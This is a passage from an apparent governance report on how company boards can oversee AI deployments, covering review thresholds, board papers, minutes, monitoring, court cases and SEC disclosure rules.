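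Management instead launches four regional pilots, each handling 500,000 claims. Each pilot produces 7,500 wrongful denials worth $9 million, which is well within management's limit, so none goes to the board. Within a year the insurer is running the whole project, with wrongful denials worth $36 million. The managers may not have meant to avoid the board, since starting with one region is a sensible way to test a model.

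A rule that adds up related projects prevents this. Moonpig's £12 million limit on commitments covers "a series of related commitments or arrangements". That limit counts payments and receipts, so it might cover four vendor contracts but miss four sets of wrongful denials. The insurer's rule should therefore add up possible harm across related projects, and treat projects as related if they use substantially the same model, serve the same purpose or belong to one plan.

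The insurer also has to decide when to add up the pilots. With a running total, the first two come to $18 million and the third brings the total to $27 million, which requires the board's approval. By then the model is already deciding half of all claims. Counting the full planned scale at the outset is better, because the $36 million project would go to the board before the first pilot. The running total is still useful if management really has no plan beyond the first region. It should include every pilot still in operation and never reset. Otherwise, management could launch two regions in December and two in January and show only $18 million in each year.

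The calculation also depends on an estimate. If the project team predicts an error rate of 1%, the figure falls to $24 million and management can approve the project alone. If the team keeps the 1.5% rate but assumes that appeals will correct two-thirds of the wrongful denials, the figure falls to $12 million. Someone outside the team should make the estimate and leave out the effect of safeguards such as appeals. The insurer could also add a trigger that needs no estimate, such as requiring board review of any model that decides more than 250,000 claims a year. Each pilot would then qualify for board review on its own.

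The directors should still make this decision even if management argues that human claims handlers wrongly deny 2% of claims, and that the model would therefore wrongly deny 10,000 fewer customers a year. If true, that is a good reason for the directors to approve the model.

### Vendor updates, new features, pilots and unapproved use

A system can also cross a threshold after its approval. *Board Oversight of AI* (Erpenbach, 2026) describes how a system can keep its approval and place on the risk register while its practical role changes. For example, a tool meant to support a decision in effect makes it because employees defer to the tool, or a program adopted to summarize documents starts to rank them.

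Vendors cause some of these changes. Law360's article notes that some vendors can update a model without the customer's prior approval. A rule like Moonpig's on contracts for business-critical systems may not catch these updates, because a routine update can leave the contract unchanged. A company can negotiate for advance notice of material changes and regularly run the same test cases to detect changes the vendor didn't mention. In Singapore, financial institutions will be accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

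New features in existing software are harder to notice than new purchases. Suppose a vendor updates a company's recruitment software with a tool that ranks candidates, and an administrator switches it on. No purchase, contract or project triggers a review. The company could require someone to rate any feature that scores people or changes important records before an administrator enables it. Administrators could still enable spelling correction without asking.

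Pilots become permanent mainly because nobody has to decide that they should. Each pilot should have a limit on how many customers it affects and an end date, after which it stops unless someone with the right authority extends it. If the company has already dismissed the employees who used to do the work, the project is no longer a pilot. A pilot's budget can also understate the cost of wider use. Solway and Flynn point out that Duolingo, the language-learning company, disclosed higher operating costs and pressure on its gross margin as customers adopted its premium AI features.

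A threshold for board review works only for AI systems that someone reports. Samsung restricted tools like ChatGPT after discovering that employees had pasted source code and internal meeting content into it. A ban may only make employees hide what they use, so a company should also offer an approved tool and answer requests for others quickly.

Erpenbach recommends treating material updates, changes of provider and new integrations as events that may reopen an approval. A company then needs a test for which changes count. A simple one is whether the changed system, if it were new, would get a higher risk rating or meet a board trigger. Boeing's 2016 change to MCAS would probably have met this test.

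### The officer who must escalate

Solway and Flynn imagine a company where the chief operating officer sponsors one AI system, the chief information officer approves another, and business units launch their own chatbots. After a customer complains, no executive can say which models are in use, who approved them or who can shut them down. The board responds by naming a single accountable executive.

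The rule should require this officer to escalate any decision that meets a trigger, and it should set a deadline for doing so. The deadline should fall before the company signs a long contract, dismisses employees or does anything else it can't easily undo. The officer also needs a deputy and the right to contact the committee's chair directly.

The project's sponsor is a poor choice for this role, and so is anyone whose pay depends on launching AI. Some companies now reward executives for adopting it. *Tracking AI Disclosures Across Corporate America* (Chen, 2026) reports that from 2026 the aerospace company Textron bases 5% of its annual incentive program on AI adoption and use. A chief risk officer or general counsel may be on the same bonus plan as other executives, so the board should check how they are paid before choosing one.

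When an officer decides not to escalate a close call, she should write a short note explaining why. A note written at the time makes it much easier to tell an honest misjudgment from a decision to avoid the directors.

### The full board or a committee

Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have delegated AI oversight to a specific committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026).

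The full board should make decisions that would change what the company does or could threaten its survival. But it meets rarely (Mitie's normally meets six times a year) and has little time for detail. The *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) from Republic Services, an American waste company, describes an AI "deep dive" for the whole board in 2026, with guest speakers and the company's own technology leaders. The statement's list of the risks each committee handles includes cybersecurity, on which the audit committee receives an update every quarter, but not AI. A deep dive can teach directors a lot, but it is a weak substitute for regular reports.

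The audit committee at Accenture, the consulting firm, regularly oversees AI and updates the board. Audit committees understand controls and usually work closely with internal auditors, but they have a heavy workload and tend to concentrate on finance, as Boeing's did.

A risk committee suits the bank's lending model better, since it already considers how much risk the bank should accept. Chen reports that Visa and the software company Intuit both use a combined audit and risk committee. That avoids disputes over which committee is responsible, but the combined committee has even more to do. Either kind of committee may also focus on what could go wrong, so that nobody asks whether the company is investing too little in AI.

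At Penguin Solutions, a technology company, a board committee on cybersecurity and technology risk oversees how the company implements generative AI. Directors on such a committee are more likely to understand the systems, but they may treat a hiring model as an engineering matter and overlook discrimination. The other directors may assume the committee has dealt with it.

Most companies would probably do best to have one committee review AI regularly and approve most major AI decisions, and to send the few largest to the full board. Akin Gump suggests writing the responsibility into the charter of an existing committee. The charter should also state whether the committee can approve a system or only discuss it. If it lacks the power to approve, its approval would not satisfy a rule that reserves the decision for the board or an authorized committee.

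### Keeping directors from being swamped

The main objection to low thresholds is that they give directors too much paperwork and slow the company down. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, warned Singapore's regulator about "parallel, duplicative processes", especially where AI is embedded in services that are not mainly about AI. It wanted oversight to depend on context, use and impact.

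Triggers for board review could send directors more AI decisions than they can properly consider. Suppose a bank has 400 uses of AI and 40 of them meet a trigger in a year. A board that meets six times a year would face an average of almost seven AI decisions at each meeting, on top of its other business, and a project that just missed one meeting would wait about two months for the next. Directors would probably start approving papers they had barely read, leaving the bank with a record of approvals but very little oversight.

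Varying what the directors have to do is better than raising every threshold, which would solve this problem but miss dangerous systems. The bank's risk committee might vote on the five most serious uses and receive a short quarterly summary of the other 35, while management handles the remaining 360 under a policy the board has approved. Solway and Flynn want AI on the agenda of every board meeting. That seems excessive for a company that uses AI mostly for office work, but sensible for one whose main product depends on it.

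Directors can also approve a project in stages. The insurer's board could vote once to let the claims model handle 500,000 claims and to let management raise the limit to 2,000,000 if the rate of wrongful denials stays below 1%. Management would have to return to the board only if the rate reached 1% or the plan changed. The committee can hold a special meeting or act by written consent when a decision can't wait.

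The first thresholds will probably be wrong, so the board should review them every year. If directors approve dozens of systems without asking a question, the thresholds are probably too low. If they learn about an important system from a newspaper, the thresholds are too high or someone has ignored them. Moonpig reviews its list of matters reserved for the board annually, and in 2024 it raised its general limit from £10 million to £12 million.

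## What the board should see, ask and record

A rule that an AI decision must go to the board achieves little if the paper the directors receive leaves them nothing to decide. Suppose the health insurer's board is now considering the claims model. The model would decide 2,000,000 claims a year and wrongly deny about 1.5% of them, while human claims handlers wrongly deny 2%. Most directors would approve the model on those figures alone, without knowing enough to make a good decision.

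### A paper that leaves directors a choice

The quickest way to tell whether a board paper gives directors a real decision is to check what management asks them to do. If management asks them to "note" the claims model, it has already decided. If the decision is real, management asks them to approve, change or reject the plan before the company signs the contract, and explains the consequences of rejecting it.

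The rest of the difference lies in the detail. The entries below are invented.

| Subject | Enough to inform | Enough to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Modernize claims handling" | Cut the average wait from nine days to two and save $14 million a year |
| Alternatives | None | Hire more handlers; let the model approve claims but send every proposed denial to a person; wait a year |
| Test results | "Outperforms human handlers" | Error rates overall and for each main group of patients, with the size of the test and who ran it |
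| Who could be harmed | "Low customer impact" | Patients who may go without treatment while they appeal, with an estimate of how many |
| Legal position | "Legal has reviewed the project" | Which laws apply, and where the lawyers are unsure |
| Dissent among staff | Nothing | Two of the five testers would delay the launch, with their reasons in their own words |
| Conditions for stopping | "Management will monitor performance" | Handlers take over if wrongful denials reach 2% in any month |
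| Owner | "The business" | The head of claims, by name, who can switch the model off without asking anyone |

Test results need the most care, because an average can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose staff outside the project team run the model on 4,000 past claims and it wrongly denies 60, or 1.5%. Of those claims, 400 came from patients with rare illnesses, and the model wrongly denies 24 of them, or 6%, compared with 1% for everyone else. Over a full year, patients with rare illnesses would make a tenth of the claims but receive 12,000 of the 30,000 wrongful denials. If human handlers wrongly deny 3% of these patients' claims, the model would make 10,000 fewer wrongful denials overall but twice as many for patients with rare illnesses. Directors might accept that trade or look for a way around it, but they need the error rates for each group to consider it.

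The test is also small. With 60 errors in 4,000 claims, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.2% to 1.9%, or 24,000 to 38,000 wrongful denials a year. At the upper end, the model is barely better than the handlers. The range for rare illnesses is wider, from about 4% to 9%. The paper should also explain how the testers decided that a denial was wrong. If they only compared the model's answers with the handlers' original decisions, they counted the handlers' mistakes as correct.

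The most useful alternative is often a smaller version of the same project. If the model could only approve claims, and a person decided every proposed denial, the insurer would save much of the time and avoid most of the danger. Project teams rarely suggest such an option because it makes their plan look less necessary.

Dissent is the easiest part of a board paper to lose, because each manager who edits the paper has a reason to soften it. The people who ran the tests should write their own paragraph in the paper, or the head of testing should attend the meeting. If nobody objected, the paper should list who had the chance to object.

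### Long board packs and private AI summaries

Directors can miss even a good paper in a large board pack, the bundle of documents they receive before a meeting. Justice Michael Lee, who decided the Star Entertainment case (*ASIC v Bekier*), described how the pack had grown from "a modest bundle of papers designed to assist judgment" into "an electronic publishing project". According to *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), he explained that managers include everything partly to inform the board and partly to protect themselves from criticism, and that directors then read what looks central, scan the rest and assume that someone would have highlighted anything alarming.

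At Star that assumption was wrong, because the chief executive's reports sometimes understated relevant information, according to Clayton Utz. The directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived minutes before it began. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lee criticised this argument and relied on an earlier ruling that a board can and must control the information it receives. The directors still won, because they could rely on the chief executive and the chief legal officer to bring serious risks to them.

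A board can limit the main paper on a major AI decision to, say, ten pages, require the worst test result to appear on the first page, and refuse to vote on papers that arrive the same day. Lee (2026) said in an August 2026 lecture, *All the Right Notes*, that the Star directors had trouble keeping their attention on what mattered, although they had enough information.

Many directors now use AI to summarize long board packs, and Lee thought it would be naive to deny this. He did not object to the practice itself, though AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals* quotes him as writing that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". Mark Neely's *AI in the boardroom: what Australian courts are telling directors* (2026) quotes his concern about a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on such summaries without any agreed policy. He wanted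 any use of AI to be "controlled and transparent", and he thought boards would be prudent to adopt formal policies on it.

These remarks did not decide the case, since the events at Star happened before ChatGPT existed. No court appears to have held a director liable merely for reading a summary. In another Australian case from 2026, two directors of a private company asked ChatGPT, instead of a lawyer, how to remove a third. ChatGPT cited a clause that was not in the company's constitution. Neely reports that the judge ruled against the two directors and observed that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser".

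Summaries are most dangerous when they summarize other summaries. The insurer's managers might use AI to condense an 80-page test report into one page, and a director might then use AI to condense the whole board pack. Either step could drop the 6% error rate for rare illnesses without anyone at the meeting realizing it. Sharry and colleagues recommend that management disclose how it used AI to prepare the papers and that directors disclose how they used it to read them. They also warn that these AI chats, including a director's private summary, may have to be handed over in later court proceedings.

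Directors are safer using AI to search a board pack than to shorten it. A director could ask for every test result worse than the one in the covering summary, with page numbers, and then read those pages. The search may miss something, so she still has to read the main paper in full.

Besides reading, directors need to prepare questions. The Chief Justice of New South Wales, Andrew Bell, has urged directors to keep asking probing questions about AI, according to Lawyers Weekly's *AI regulation lag no excuse for directors, Chief Justice says*. The best questions are hard to answer with a prepared slide. A director can ask the head of testing what result would have led her to recommend against the launch. If she can't name one, the test could not have stopped the project. Directors can also ask what management cut from earlier drafts, which steps the company could not undo after a year, and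 who would do the work if the model had to be switched off tomorrow.

### Approval in name only

A recent court decision about an American government agency shows how approval can become a formality. In April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars and institutions. The law gave the agency's chair authority over the grants, but a federal judge in New York found in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) that two officials from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had made the decisions instead.

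One of them, Justin Fox, pasted short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), with an answer of less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither official read the grant applications. ChatGPT's answers went into the spreadsheets the officials used to choose which grants to cancel. It classified the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI, on the grounds that the project would celebrate the culture of the period.

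The acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had produced these reasons. He asked the officials to spare projects where the stated reason showed no connection to DEI, and they refused. "It's your decision," he wrote to them. Fox had told him they were "getting pressure from the top", but the other official later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that Fox's claim was a tactic to hurry McDonald. The cancellation letters went out over McDonald's name, which DOGE staff had typed and which McMahon called "a fig leaf". McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions, but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

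McMahon also looked for any sign that the officials had reviewed ChatGPT's answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a case in which he had read one, disagreed with it and kept the grant. The government attributed any bias in the classifications to ChatGPT, but McMahon rejected this argument because ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". She ruled the cancellations unlawful because they violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no authority to make them.

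This law does not govern company boards, but a board could easily face similar facts. The insurer's directors would be in McDonald's position if management brought them the claims model after signing the contract, invented a deadline, and left out how it had reached its recommendation. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a law firm's advice to companies, concludes that human sign-off may offer little protection if the review is too superficial to catch errors.

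A lack of disagreement is only a warning sign, since a reviewer may agree with a tool because it is right. To interpret it, directors need to know how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the claims model denies 10 of every 100 claims, and one of those 10 denials is wrong. An employee who checks 1,000 denials should then find about 100 errors, and if she overrules none, her review is worthless. If only one denial in 1,000 were wrong, directors could learn almost nothing from her overruling none. A company can test its reviewers by adding cases it already knows are wrong to the ones they check.

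It's harder to test a board this way, because directors see few decisions and may get a plan changed before the formal vote. But if a board has approved 40 AI proposals over several years without altering, delaying or rejecting any, and no earlier drafts show its influence, it probably hasn't been exercising its own judgment.

### Minutes that record questions and changes

Good minutes make it possible to tell whether a board did its work or only signed off. In his 2024 lecture *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes*, Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, advises recording who attended, how long the meeting lasted, what the directors decided and whether they were unanimous. He says the minutes should also cover the main factors the directors considered and identify the papers they used, which the company should keep with the minutes. He mentions companies that routinely shredded presentations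 after board meetings.

Strine warns against attributing remarks to particular directors in the minutes. If the minutes name two of ten directors as speaking, a reader may conclude that the other eight said nothing. He also warns that the space given to each item may not reflect how long the board discussed it. Some companies write part of the minutes in advance, so a tax item that took five minutes may fill two and a half pages while a 90-minute debate gets a short paragraph.

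The insurer can follow this advice and still show that its directors did some work. An entry might read:

> The board asked why the model wrongly denied 6% of claims from patients with rare illnesses. Management attributed this to a shortage of past cases. At the board's request, management amended the proposal so that human handlers will continue to decide claims from these patients. The board voted eight to two to approve the amended proposal for up to 500,000 claims a year. It considered the independent test report of May 3, which is filed with these minutes. Management will report in July on whether enough handlers remain to take over if the model is withdrawn.

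Anyone reading this later can see what the board knew, what it changed and what it was still waiting for, even though it names no director. "The board discussed the claims model and approved it" would be just as true but would show almost nothing. The board can also check the promise about July at its next meeting. Strine points out that directors often ask for follow-up, but even when they get it, the record may not show this if nobody prepared the minutes promptly.

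He recommends approving minutes at the next meeting, while memories are fresh, and preferably after some discussion. Delaware judges give less weight to minutes that a board approves in bulk or after learning the outcome. Prompt approval also lets directors correct a misstated condition, such as the limit of 500,000 claims, before management builds the AI system around the mistake.

Strine now works with Wachtell Lipton, and much of his argument is that good minutes help directors win lawsuits. That gives companies a reason to polish them. AI software can now record a meeting and draft the minutes, which may change this. A recording would be better evidence than any minutes, but directors who knew a court might hear it would probably ask fewer awkward questions. Short minutes that record the questions and the changes seem a reasonable compromise.

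### Reports after approval, and how auditors check them

The board's approval rests on a test of past claims, so the directors need to find out how the model performs on new ones. With rare illnesses excluded, the model should wrongly deny about 1% of its 500,000 claims, or 5,000 a year. If management counts only successful appeals, and one in ten of those patients appeals and wins, the board will see 500 wrongful denials, an error rate of 0.1%. To find the real figure, the insurer has to take a random sample of claims every month and have experienced handlers decide them again without seeing the model's answer.

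The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If the insurer samples 2,000 claims a month and the true rate of wrongful denials is 1%, it should find about 20, and chance alone would almost never push the number to 40. With only 200 claims, it should find about two, but it would find four or more about one month in seven even if the model hadn't changed. Directors who got that many false alarms would soon ignore them.

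A useful report would fit on two pages. It would give the error rate for each main group of patients, the number of claims the model had decided compared with the approved limit, how often staff overruled it, serious complaints, any changes to the model, and how many handlers could still take over from the model. For a new system, monthly reports to the responsible committee are sensible for the first six months, and the committee could then move to quarterly reports if nothing has gone wrong.

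Scheduled reports are too slow for emergencies. The model decides 125,000 claims a quarter. If its rate of wrongful denials rose to 5% the day after a quarterly report, 6,250 patients would have their claims wrongly denied before the next one, instead of 1,250. The board should therefore decide in advance what requires an unscheduled report. For the insurer, the list could include:

- a monthly sample in which wrongful denials reach 2%
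- serious injury to a patient after a wrongful denial
- a regulator's inquiry about the model
- a major change by the vendor, or a safeguard that someone has switched off
- use of the model on claims the board excluded

If the board's conditions require stopping the model, the owner should stop it before reporting the problem. A 24-hour deadline for reporting serious harm is realistic, since Boeing's managers worked toward one after the 737 MAX crashes.

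These reports still come from the people who run the model, so internal auditors need to check them. They should draw their own sample of claims from the system's logs instead of accepting the project team's, then recalculate the figures in the last board report. They should also trace individual cases to check that serious complaints reached the board and that the incidents reported to it match the original files. They need to confirm that the model version in use is the one the directors approved, and that nobody has quietly changed the definition of a wrongful denial.

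The New York case shows the risk of starting with management's own file. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. None explained how it had chosen the grants or mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, including evidence of how the officials had used ChatGPT. An auditor who had read only the first set might have found it orderly. Prompts, outputs and system logs are harder to tidy up afterwards, provided the company keeps them.

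### What surveys of directors can show

Surveys suggest that many boards do little of this. According to AICD, PwC's 2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey in the United States found that two-thirds of boards were not yet incorporating AI into their oversight. AICD also cites Canadian research by Professor Michael Hartmann, in which 86% of directors said AI was not yet part of their regular strategy discussions. Only a small minority received continuing training on AI.

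AICD gives no sample size for either figure, and the two can't be combined because they measure different things. A board might watch the risks of AI closely but seldom discuss it as strategy, or do the reverse. The American figure is also more than a year old, which is a long time in AI. That figure is probably compatible with the finding that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given AI oversight to a committee, since the largest companies tend to formalize oversight first.

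Directors who seldom use AI themselves may still understand it. AICD's research, based on interviews with directors and other practitioners, found that many directors had no access to a secure company system or worried about the legal risk. Hartmann found that the most technologically sophisticated boards were among the most cautious users.

The larger weakness is that directors are describing their own work. A director who says her board "incorporates AI into its oversight" may mean a monthly report on error rates or a single presentation by a guest speaker. Directors who answer may also be more engaged than those who don't, in which case oversight is worse than the results show. No survey of directors can measure how often management bypasses them, because a director can't report a decision she never heard about.

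## Checking public filings and questioning the company

An outside investigator usually starts with the company's filings, press releases and executives' public statements, without access to minutes or board papers. These public sources rarely prove that management bypassed the board, but they can show roughly when management acted, which rule applied at the time and where the company has contradicted itself. Those details are enough for the investigator to ask the company precise questions.

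### Dating the decision and finding the rule

Suppose a listed American bank announces its small-business lending model in a press release on September 9, 2026. The risk committee's charter, posted on the bank's website, requires the committee to approve any AI model that decides loans. Asking whether the committee approved the model before September 9 may not show whether it was bypassed, because approval may have been due by a different date or under a different rule.

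Companies often use an AI system for months before announcing it. Vendors advertise new customers, employers name the software in job advertisements, and executives promote it on quarterly calls with investors. Large American employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and many states publish the notices. In this example, the vendor wrote on January 12 that the bank was "live in four states". The investigator should note every available date, including those of the contract, the first real loan decision, the national launch and the dismissal of loan officers. The most important is the last date on which directors could realistically have refused the plan, usually well before the press release.

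She then needs the documents that were in force on that date. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American public companies disclose, keeps their filings in a free database called EDGAR. If the bank files its proxy statement every March, the latest one available on January 12, 2026 was filed in March 2025. Charters are harder to date because companies overwrite them on their websites, though the Internet Archive often has copies of the old pages. The SEC requires companies to publish the charters of their audit, compensation and nominating committees, if those committees have them. The charter of a risk or technology committee may never have been public.

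Suppose an archived copy of the charter shows that the bank added the approval requirement in June. The January launch then did not violate the charter, and the case looks more like an oversight gap than a bypass, unless another rule applied or management misled the board. The June change is also worth investigating, because the directors may have added the requirement after finding out about the model.

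The last step is to set the company's statements side by side and list the conflicts. For the invented bank, the list might look like this:

| What the bank published | What conflicts with it | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report, February: the bank "may in the future" use AI to decide loans | The vendor, January: the model is live in four states | The vendor was describing a trial on past applications | On what date did the model first decide a real application? |
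| Proxy statement, March: the risk committee reviews major new models before launch | The charter did not mention AI models until June | The committee used its general power over credit risk | Did the committee review this model, and when? |
| Chief executive, July: the model decides most small-business loans | Press release, September: employees make every final decision | Employees confirm each of the model's decisions | How often do employees overrule the model? |

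Executives also exaggerate, so a conflict may mean only that a boast was false. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company. Presto had told investors that its AI product removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when most orders still needed human help. An investigator should check that the company actually uses a system before looking for the board's approval of it.

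### What American rules require

The main rule on disclosing the board's role is Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. Since 2010 it has required a company to describe the extent of its board's role in overseeing risk, usually in the proxy statement. The rule does not mention AI, so the bank could comply by explaining that the audit committee handles financial reporting and the risk committee handles credit, without disclosing whether either committee knows about the lending model. The bank also doesn't have to disclose which decisions it reserves for directors, how they voted or what management told them. Many foreign companies listed in the United States are exempt from the proxy rules.

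The SEC has a specific disclosure rule for board oversight of cybersecurity but no equivalent for AI. Item 106, which it adopted in 2023, requires a company to describe its board's oversight of cyber risk, name any responsible committee and explain how that committee learns about the risk.

Other rules can lead a company to disclose facts about an AI system, but not about the board's role in it. Companies must describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports and discuss known trends likely to affect their results. They must also promptly report a material contract outside the ordinary course of business, but a bank's $2 million software contract would not normally qualify.

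The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee tried to fill this gap in December 2025. It voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend new disclosures about AI, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose the board's oversight, "if any", of AI deployment, and report the material effects of AI on their operations and customers. The words "if any" would help an investigator, who could reasonably infer that a board exercised no oversight if its company had to disclose any and disclosed none.

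Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, rejected the idea before the committee voted. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, Atkins (2025) argued that existing rules already require companies to disclose material information about AI, and that the SEC should not write special requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. Hester Peirce, another Republican commissioner, doubted that companies should make uniform disclosures when they use AI so differently. Caroline Crenshaw, the Democratic commissioner, called the recommendation "very helpful" in *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (Crenshaw, 2025), but she was about to leave. Crowell & Moring expected that the SEC, which would soon have only Republican members, would not act.

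Atkins is right that the bank already has to warn investors if its lending model could cause serious losses. But that duty concerns whether AI matters to the business, so a company can fully disclose a danger that its directors have never discussed. The better argument against the recommendation is that companies would meet it with a standard paragraph. Even so, that paragraph would usually name a committee, and an investigator could then ask what the committee did.

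### Why the counts of board oversight differ

Several organizations have counted how many American companies disclose board oversight of AI, with results from 6% to 54%. The broadest count comes from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser, which advises investors how to vote. Its *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found disclosed oversight at 245 of 3,048 companies. ISS-Corporate, an affiliate that sells services to companies, published separate figures for 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence and Governance*. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, by Sarah Wenger of Glass Lewis, the other large proxy adviser, found the highest rate, 54%. It covered the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, which are among the largest American companies.

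| Count | Companies | Data | Board oversight of AI | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 | Public disclosures, as of January 2026 | 8% | 9% |
| ISS-Corporate | Russell 3000 | 2025 disclosures | 6% | 6% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | 2025 disclosures | 22% | 24% |
| Source cited by the SEC's advisory committee | S&P 500 | Not specified | 15% | Not given |
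| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 proxy statements | 54% | 45% |

Company size explains much of the spread. The Russell 3000 includes many small companies with short proxy statements and few staff to write them. The 54% figure for the S&P 100 and the 22% figure for the S&P 500 can both be right, even though the S&P 500 includes the S&P 100. If 54 of the S&P 100 companies disclosed oversight, about 56 of the other 400, or 14%, would have to do so for the overall figure to be 22%, which seems plausible.

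The 15% figure is harder to reconcile with Wenger's because it would leave only 21 disclosing companies among the other 400, or about 5%. The two counts probably used different definitions or dates. For example, if a proxy statement lists AI among a dozen subjects that the audit committee discusses, one researcher might count that as oversight while another might require a clear assignment of responsibility. Wenger counted oversight by either a committee or the full board. Of the companies that disclosed any, 63% named a committee, or about 34 of the S&P 100. That is well below the "nearly half" of Fortune 100 boards that Latham & Watkins reported, although the two lists overlap heavily.

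Only 28% of the S&P 100 disclosed both board oversight and an AI policy. By subtraction, about 17% disclosed a policy but no board oversight. The second group is worth questioning because these companies have rules for AI, but the public can't tell whether any director approved them.

Companies are much more willing to disclose AI as a risk than to describe how their boards oversee it. By one count, the share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. The source cited by the SEC's advisory committee put the share at 60%, which is still four times its figure for board oversight. One likely reason is that warning investors about a risk helps protect a company if they later sue, while describing what the board does gives them a statement to check.

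Disclosures about directors' expertise have also grown quickly. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, report for the accounting firm EY that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. Only 5% of S&P 500 directors had such experience, up from 1%. In its much broader group of companies, ISS found that 16% had a director with specialized AI skills. Companies largely decide for themselves what counts as experience, so a director who once ran a software firm may qualify at one company and not at another. Directors' expertise also doesn't help if management never brings the decision to the board.

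### Silence, boilerplate and false statements

A company can have an AI policy, or a committee that reviews AI every quarter, without disclosing either, so ISS goes too far when it infers from its figures that most companies are using AI in a "policy vacuum". The 8% figure probably underestimates the share of boards that oversee AI, since about a third of those in PwC's survey of directors were doing so.

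The omission of AI from a proxy statement means more when the statement is otherwise detailed. If a bank's statement lists fifteen subjects for its risk committee, down to the insurance on its buildings, the absence of AI is at least odd. It would be odder still if the previous year's statement included AI, so an investigator should compare at least three years of proxy statements.

General statements of oversight are also weak evidence, as the three companies Wenger examined show. Meta's privacy and product compliance committee oversees "artificial intelligence development and implementation" as part of product compliance. Citigroup's technology committee reviews trends including AI, and information from management about generative AI, which produces text or images. That wording might not cover a conventional model that scores loan applicants, although another committee could be responsible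 for it. At Lockheed Martin, the full board keeps primary oversight, and three committees oversee particular uses, such as AI in accounting or in classified programs.

Lockheed's description is the most useful of the three, because an investigator could use it to work out which directors should have heard about a given system. But none of the passages Wenger quotes commits directors to approving a system before launch. Wenger also suggests that Lockheed may have faced no AI proposals from shareholders in 2025 because its disclosures satisfied them. That is possible, but campaigners also tend to choose companies that consumers know, and consumers know Meta much better than Lockheed.

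A specific false statement is more serious because it can be securities fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. A shareholder who sues has to identify a false or misleading statement that would matter to investors and show that whoever made it knew it was false or was reckless. She must also link it to a loss, typically a fall in the share price when the truth came out. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about Macquarie Infrastructure, that failing to disclose something counts as a misleading statement under the rule only if it makes what the company did say misleading.

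Courts are unwilling to treat vague assurances as fraud. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over the health insurer Cigna's general statements about its compliance efforts because it considered them too generic for investors to rely on. A suit over the statement "Our board is committed to responsible AI" would probably fail for the same reason. Someone can check a more specific statement, such as "Our risk committee approves every AI model before we use it to decide loans."

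Suits about AI have depended on a similar distinction. Upstart, whose AI model helps banks decide on personal loans, faced a class action after its share price collapsed in 2022. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let claims proceed over specific statements about the model's performance, including its ability to adapt to changes in the economy, and dismissed others as vague praise. Shareholders of the property company Zillow alleged that executives credited better pricing models for the progress of its home-buying business while managers were raising offers above the models' prices. A judge let much of that suit proceed. Both cases concerned how well a system worked, and neither settles how a court would treat a false statement about what directors did.

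The closest comparison may be the SEC's case against SolarWinds, the software company whose directors a Delaware court had cleared of failed oversight. In 2024 a federal judge in New York let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a description of password and access controls on the company's website, but dismissed claims over more general publicity. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 without having proved fraud. The Delaware and New York rulings suggest that a company has wide freedom to choose weak controls, but much less to tell investors that they are strong.

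Risk factors can also mislead by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. A federal appeals court revived part of a suit against Alphabet on this ground in 2021. Alphabet had warned investors about privacy failures in general terms after its leaders had allegedly learned of a real one at its social network, Google+. The bank's February warning in the table above, that it "may in the future" use AI to decide loans, has the same defect if the model was already deciding them.

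A bypass can make this kind of fraud harder to prove. Suppose the head of lending hides the model from the risk committee, and the lawyers who draft the proxy statement write that the committee approves every model. The statement is false, but the people who wrote and approved it did not know that. Rule 14a-9, a separate rule on proxy statements, may help because some courts require only negligence. The shareholder would still have to connect the false statement to a harmful vote, such as the approval of a merger, which is seldom possible. And if the share price never falls, investors have little to sue for, even if the statement was a deliberate lie.

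### Questions in meetings and votes on directors

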